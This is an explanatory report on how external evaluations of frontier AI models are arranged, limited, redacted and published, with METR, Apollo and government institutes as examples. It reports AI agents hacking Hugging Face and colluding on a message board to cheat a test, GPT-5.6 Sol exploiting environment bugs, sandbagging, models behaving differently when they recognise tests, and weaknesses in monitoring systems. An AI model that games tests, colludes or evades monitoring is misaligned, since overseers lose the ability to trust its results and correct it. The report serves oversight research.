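# External evaluations of frontier AI models: how they are negotiated, disputed and acted on

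## Who evaluates frontier models and what they produce

In an external evaluation of an AI model, people whom the model's developer does not employ test the model or review the developer's claims about its risks. These evaluations focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models before release and publish some of the results. Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from these companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

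External evaluators, which include nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes, are a second source of evidence about frontier models. They produce several quite different things that are all called "evaluations", and a reader who confuses them will misjudge how much each one proves.

### The parties and what they want

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. It wants evidence it can publish, so that governments and the public can act before a catastrophe. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, has described part of its role as independently assessing developers' arguments that their models are safe. She wrote that these arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how a developer trained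 a model and built its safeguards.

Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or secretly act against instructions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests how well models can attack computer systems. A firm that sells testing needs to keep its clients as well as report accurate findings. A nonprofit depends on donors and, for unreleased models, on the developer's willingness to give it access.

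Governments have their own institutes. The UK government's founding statement for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says the mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and it exists to inform the government. It tests models for, among other things, their use in cyber-attacks and in chemical and biological misuse. It describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its entry on the government's main website puts it in the Cabinet Office.

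The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its testing serves industrial policy as well as safety, because the remit also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries and resisting what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

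The centre is small, with funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), also from the Associated Press, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings in deference to industry, while others expect the closer tie to raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding.

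Benchmark makers want scores that stay comparable from one model to the next. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC Prize, a foundation, runs a series of puzzles that are easy for people but have been difficult for models.

Developers give access for more than one reason. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to see how fast progress is because most research happens inside the companies, and that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. He also defended withholding details that were commercially sensitive or could help others go faster. Both motives are probably sincere, but they conflict in almost every agreement. Developers also have a commercial reason to give access, because an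 outside finding of low risk helps sell their products.

Foundations and individual donors pay for much of the nonprofit work, hoping to gain knowledge that the companies would not produce or would not release. Policymakers want findings they can base rules or emergency decisions on, though they do not always publish their own plans. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text as of September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

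### Four kinds of product

In a capability test, evaluators set a model tasks and record what it manages to do. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR wanted to know whether the new model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It used five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a competition in which entrants train a small language model as fast as they can. A safeguard test is similar but targets the defences around a model. METR reported that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

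A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and it produces a score for each model. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to the industry, made one called DualChem in partnership with the US centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it; they were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale kept the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests and then score well on them without being better at the underlying skill. The scores can be used to rank models, but they don't measure how much real help a novice would get from a model at 67%.

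A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how dangerous its models are. External reviewers check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, sometimes without running the model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. Among other objections, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

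An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three could establish in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR; Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, was working for METR on contract. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own test environment, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

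Six days is not long for such a question. METR had earlier set out what a thorough inquiry would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* listed the main items: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and tools to search the training data for similar episodes. METR also accepted that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts out sooner.

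### What a test result depends on

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators may test a different checkpoint from the one customers later use. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions, so that METR would not mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

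Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. They may rewrite instructions, give the model more attempts, fine-tune it (train it further on the kind of task being tested) or let it work for longer. On the last of these, the AI Security Institute found that standard evaluations limit the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

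A failure to show a capability is therefore weaker evidence than a demonstration of it. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network once, by legitimate means, it has the capability, even if later attempts fail. If it does not break in, it may lack the skill, but the harness may also have been poor, the time too short or the checkpoint too early. The model may also have deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator can make these explanations less likely by working harder on elicitation, but cannot rule them all out.

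Evaluators also need to check successes. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade, and METR's estimate of its time horizon varied widely depending on how METR treated those attempts. METR did not regard any of the resulting figures as robust.

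The asymmetry matters in practice because developers set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or take other steps, such as delaying a release. To go ahead without those steps, a developer needs to conclude that its model falls short of the threshold, and testing supports that kind of conclusion least well. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, but it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, because its own main measurement had failed. METR made no claim about Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5.

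Readers usually find external evaluators' findings in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. For example, METR's summary on Opus 5.5 appeared in Anthropic's card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

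### From the pilots of 2023 to the practice of 2026

The first well-known external evaluations had most of these weaknesses. In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the team could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and both improvements were relevant to abilities the team had found lacking. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require further experiments on the final model.

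The team left its parent organisation in December 2023 and took the name METR. It later said that it should not be described as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform the release decision.

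Many people in AI safety nevertheless assumed that METR had a standing arrangement with the developers. In 2024 a critic who tracked the companies' safety practices wrote that this was wrong, and that developers were hardly using outside evaluators before release. He distinguished evaluation from red-teaming, in which invited experts might each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, whereas an evaluation team might have spent ten thousand hours on its tests. His complaint needed one correction, since Google DeepMind had given outside groups access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn down its safety filters. But METR's list of its model evaluations supports what he wrote about METR, as it has no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024.

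Developers had reasons to be reluctant about outside testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Someone with knowledge of Anthropic's work with METR recalled that it was hard to keep a model running for outsiders while engineers were rebuilding the systems it ran on. By one second-hand account, a person at a developer considered outside evaluators slow and much worse at elicitation than the company's own staff. If that was true, it was also a reason to give evaluators more time and help.

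Government testing grew over the same period. The British AI Safety Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies it had worked with. According to NIST, the American centre has run a joint pre-release test with the British institute and evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

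By then evaluators were also examining how developers used AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger that agents inside those companies might escape human control. In the autumn METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic has separately promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems.

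Evaluators' formal authority has grown much less than their access. In its June account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on, much as it had said of the 2023 pilots. Evaluations still depend almost entirely on agreement between the developer and the evaluator. They settle what the evaluator may see, for how long, and who may cut or block the published text. Someone also has to pay for the staff and computing power. The evaluator then designs the test, the parties and their critics argue over what the result means, and the developer or a government decides what to do about it. Early limits on access affect every later step. An evaluator with ten days and an API can run only certain tests, and a developer that cites the absence of alarming results from those tests is relying on weaker evidence.

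## How access to a model before release is negotiated

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator need to agree on which version of the model the evaluator will get, how much of its workings it can see, what the developer will explain about the model, and how many requests the evaluator can send over what period. A developer can be generous on one term and strict on another, and the conclusions an evaluator can't reach depend on which terms it fails to get.

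### What the parties bargain over

Choosing which checkpoint to evaluate is difficult because the version customers will use often does not exist until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who wants more time has to start on an earlier one. METR had this problem in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told it to treat the newer one as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR says the evaluation took two weeks, but all its results for the final checkpoint date from after the bug warning.

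Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that filter out dangerous requests or answers. An evaluator with only the protected version could mistake a refusal for an inability, and users may later get round the protections. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and ask the developer to switch off the classifiers. They also need the protected version if they want to judge the safeguards.

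In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, reported that OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had given outside evaluators versions of their models without refusal training. It reported that Google DeepMind had only switched off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of this information came from the companies' own survey answers, and neither xAI nor Google DeepMind named its evaluators.

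Recent models write out a chain of thought, a record of their reasoning, before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The full record helps an evaluator tell an honest failure from deliberate underperformance, and it may include a remark by the model that it is probably being tested. OpenAI let METR see the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but did not provide zero data retention, a setting under which the developer keeps no copy of what the evaluator sends and receives. Evaluators want this setting because test tasks kept on a developer's servers could end up in later training data. METR read the reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming, but the sample was too small for METR to draw a confident conclusion.

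An evaluator who can only send requests and read the responses has "black-box" access. Deeper access includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Without permission to fine-tune the model, an evaluator cannot tell whether a little further training would bring out a dangerous skill, and so knows little about what a thief, or a customer who can buy fine-tuning, could do with it. Without activations, the evaluator cannot check whether a model that behaved well had detected that it was being tested. Black-box testing is also a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger.

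Testing cannot answer some questions, and for these the evaluator depends on what the developer is willing to say. METR sent OpenAI a checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Without them, it could not have excluded the possibility that OpenAI's own staff were getting far better results with some internal tool, so its conclusion of low risk holds only if OpenAI's answers were accurate and complete.

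Limits on the number of requests matter most when a behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, an evaluator limited to 100 runs has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they capped evaluators' requests, though at a higher level than customers'; Z.ai reported no cap. Developers can partly offset a tight quota by sharing log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next fragment of text. An evaluator can then estimate how often the model would give a certain answer without sampling it hundreds of times.

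### A common scale for access

Developers and evaluators mostly settle the terms of pre-release access case by case. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interpretation.

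Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate dimensions. Access to the model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access, in which the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal workings. Information covers the training data, deployment plans, internal test results and safeguards, and the developer can disclose each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form. Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three access levels and match each level to a standard that the Code uses.

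| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests; read replies and raw reasoning; use several checkpoints and a helpful-only version; switch classifiers on and off | Topics included in or excluded from training; the standing instructions the model runs under; brief statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
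| AL2 | Also fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; change how the model selects its words; read log-probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations; fine-tune towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing; examine classifiers directly | Also a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; the design of the developer's harness | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

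Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a model with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 might suit cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. Some evidence supports their view that developers can clearly provide AL2 today. OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune a model and read log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of their classifiers. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an external evaluator trying white-box methods on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

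The scheme's weak point is its time requirement. AL1, the lowest level, is supposed to describe what developers already accept as good practice, yet it requires 20 business days, and the paper cites evaluations that lasted less than a week. On the public record, most evaluations are too short to meet AL1. The paper relied on published information, so it may have missed exceptions. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an evaluator had had more than five weeks, and Google DeepMind gave its longest window as between three and five weeks.

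A shared scale also helps only if people use it in the same way. A taskforce on secure access convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the three levels in its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). But the report put raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues had put both in AL1. A developer and an evaluator could sign an agreement for "AL1 access" and then disagree about whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning.

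### How long evaluators get

Developers do not always disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model before release, so any list of these periods is incomplete. The broadest public list is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, who compiled it with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the entries against system cards and evaluators' reports.

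| Model and release date | Evaluator | Test window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
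| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; US centre | Eight days; one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; US centre | Three working days; one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biology tests) | 2 to 9 April, on two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | METR |

These windows have not grown steadily longer as models have become more capable. The longest in the table dates from the summer of 2025 and the shortest from early 2026. All are shorter than 20 business days, though the figures are not strictly comparable because some count the days the evaluator had access and others the days it worked. An evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test it. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR listed what OpenAI had provided but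 did not say for how long.

In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests, try simple ways to bypass safeguards and find obvious weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, it usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one to a model that behaves in an unfamiliar way, build a harness suited to the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task are also hard to fit in, because the evaluator has to recruit participants and give them time to work. The conclusions that a short window rules out are therefore mostly negative ones, such as that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which testing supports least well however long it lasts.

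Apollo Research received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. That was probably the right decision, since readers might have taken a hurried assessment for a clean result. The launch went ahead without Apollo's findings, which shows how little an evaluator can do about a deadline.

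### Why developers limit access

Developers' main security worry is that access could help someone copy or misuse a model. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Log-probabilities reveal more than answers do, and researchers have used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a classifier has information useful to criminals. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

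Hurel and colleagues tried to sort these worries by severity. Their taskforce consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators, and produced an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. Part of the matrix follows.

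| Kind of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading replies | Medium | n/a | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | n/a | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | n/a | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

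The ratings partly support developers' reluctance to grant deeper access. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and permission to read them could make theft much easier. But black-box access, which developers already grant, is also rated "high" in one column, so refusing anything deeper does not make a developer safe.

The matrix is also too coarse to settle the main disagreement about internal access. It puts activations and weights in the same row, which it rates "high" for theft because someone could steal the weights. An evaluator who reads activations through an API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, poses a smaller risk than that rating suggests, though activations can still help a skilled attacker reconstruct parts of a model. Fine-tuning also poses less risk than its rating suggests when the evaluator works on an isolated copy that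 no customer will use.

Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. None of the incidents they cite involves an evaluator leaking a closed model it was testing before release. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which appeared in full on a file-sharing network soon after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023. Meta had given those researchers the model's weights, which is more than the evaluators discussed here usually request. Google supported the taskforce's work and has an interest in how much access evaluators can demand, but the report argues against blanket restrictions.

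Better evidence about evaluators' own security came in August, when METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had attacked it twice that spring. In February, METR (2026) had described strict controls. Staff could log in to most services only from approved devices, only approved software could run on its computers, and researchers could open transcripts only from models they had permission to see.

The first incident, in March, happened outside that system. A researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which held a key to METR's account for public models. A fault in the researcher's app silently disabled the login page and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key and got it, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice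 because its evaluations normally involve heavy model use and produce odd error messages. The developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill to check and no spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. They appeared to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. A bug made unpublished evaluation results accessible, and the database accidentally included some data that METR classes as sensitive, a category that covers unreleased models and hidden reasoning. METR took the site down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found the bug and reported it. METR believes that the attackers never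 discovered it and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

Developers can fairly cite METR's stolen key and carelessly exposed database as proof that evaluators attract attackers and make mistakes. But these incidents do little to justify withholding access to activations or fine-tuning, because they could have happened to an evaluator with the shallowest access. They fit the taskforce's finding that stolen credentials and access left open too long make every kind of access more dangerous. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's security before the developer grants access. METR has since hired a security lead, added spending alerts where it can and separated its public websites from its internal systems. Deeper access would still increase the harm another mistake could do, so a developer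 can reasonably ask for these measures first.

The argument for accepting that extra risk is that a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, notes that several recent models have speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. A model capable of deception could behave well in the test and badly afterwards. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

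A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so reading its chain of thought is not enough. Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview and found them at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for written remarks. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should get access to at least raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Apollo also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's internal signals that it is in a test, as some developers can.

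This is good evidence that black-box tests can understate misbehaviour, though it supports some of Apollo's requests better than others. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit a model's reasoning, which is much more limited than access to activations. The argument for access to activations depends largely on Anthropic's work on its own models. Researchers also had to interpret internal numbers to get the 6.5% figure, which makes it less certain than a count of written remarks. Apollo would also benefit professionally from wider access.

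Apollo's most persuasive proposal is parity. If a developer relied on a method in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. A developer that used activations to check its own model can hardly argue that they are irrelevant, but it can still argue that sharing them is unsafe, and Apollo leaves the details of a protected testing environment for researchers to work out. One argument for embedded evaluators is that even parity in testing would leave some questions open. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

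Developers also limit access because it takes staff time and can delay a launch. Engineers have to set up special versions of the model and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard procedures and a single member of staff to coordinate each evaluation would reduce the burden. That seems plausible for the paperwork, but these changes would not free the specialists who build secure access to a model's internals. The technical tools for such access are also not ready to use at scale, because they are still inefficient for very large computations and awkward to operate.

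Launch dates probably explain the short windows better than security does. The taskforce rated lingering access as a medium risk even for simple requests, because an attacker could extract information gradually, but that is a weak reason to give a government institute only three working days. With each week of delay, a developer may lose revenue and its lead over competitors. Providing access earlier avoids the delay, but the model tested may still change. OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5 came closest to being workable. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release.

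## Working inside a developer, and what evaluators may publish

An evaluator who works in a developer's offices reads internal documents, talks to staff and learns things that would help competitors, so the two sides need to agree on what the evaluator may tell others. Deeper access does not always bring stricter terms. In June 2026 OpenAI required the right to approve METR's account of tests it had run through an API. In October Anthropic gave up that right for a METR team working in its offices.

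### Publication terms, from tightest to loosest

Under the tightest terms, the developer must approve the whole text before the evaluator can publish any of it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about safety, and it reported that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block anything that relied on non-public information, including conclusions about risk.

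OpenAI seems to have kept to the understanding, and cuts to METR's report on GPT-5 the year before were also modest. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR's account, because an approved text doesn't show how much the developer changed.

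A developer with an unlimited right to redact can remove any non-public fact from an evaluator's argument, though it can't rewrite the argument. If the evaluator must also keep the cuts secret, readers can't tell that anything is missing. METR and Redwood Research accepted terms close to these for a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which they tested the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

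OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most evaluations, since publishing a monitoring system's weaknesses in detail would help people evade it. The pilot was also never meant to give the public full transparency about the system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report. But the evaluators had not verified the fixes when OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, so the public has only OpenAI's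 word that the fixes work.

Looser terms let the evaluator tell readers about redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's 11-week review at the company, which METR published on 5 November. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's statement about the redactions in German. The statement refers to a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the removed material. According to the blogger thezvi, who quoted the report at length, METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members.

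METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its Frontier Risk Report, a May 2026 assessment of four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. As a result, some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a note.

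Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. All four stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn.

The least restrictive terms so far limit redactions to categories that the two sides name in advance. Anthropic accepted such a limit when it announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have access to its internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices but can require narrowly defined redactions, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. An earlier version of CNA's story listed customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what could be redacted. METR may publicly question a redaction provided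 it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

A closed list of what a developer may redact lets the evaluator dispute specific cuts. METR can object that a passage does not concern architecture, whereas a developer with an open-ended right can cut anything non-public without justifying it. Much still depends on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories, since an explanation of why a model became more capable may well involve its architecture.

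| Engagement | Access | What the developer could cut | Could the evaluator disclose cuts? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI (June 2026) | Final and "railfree" versions through an API; raw reasoning; written answers | Anything that depended on non-public information; OpenAI had to approve the whole post | METR described the terms, in a post that OpenAI approved | METR |
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers (May 2026) | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; non-public information about their use and monitoring | Any non-public information about the company concerned | Yes, but METR did so only for cuts it judged highly relevant | METR |
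| Monitoring pilot, OpenAI (July to August 2026) | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort | Sensitive information | Not independently | The Straits Times |
| 11-week review, Anthropic (published November 2026) | Internal research data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | thezvi |
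| Embedded METR team, Anthropic (announced October 2026) | Company hardware, offices and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and METR may publicly question them | CNA |

Developers also influence reports in ways that no contract specifies. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected the four-company report. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

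The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a clearer case. METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The evaluators stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction.

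That worry was reasonable, because the investigation had depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout. The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, but a published evaluation may still be gentler than the evaluators' private view.

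### From the September pledges to the first embedded teams

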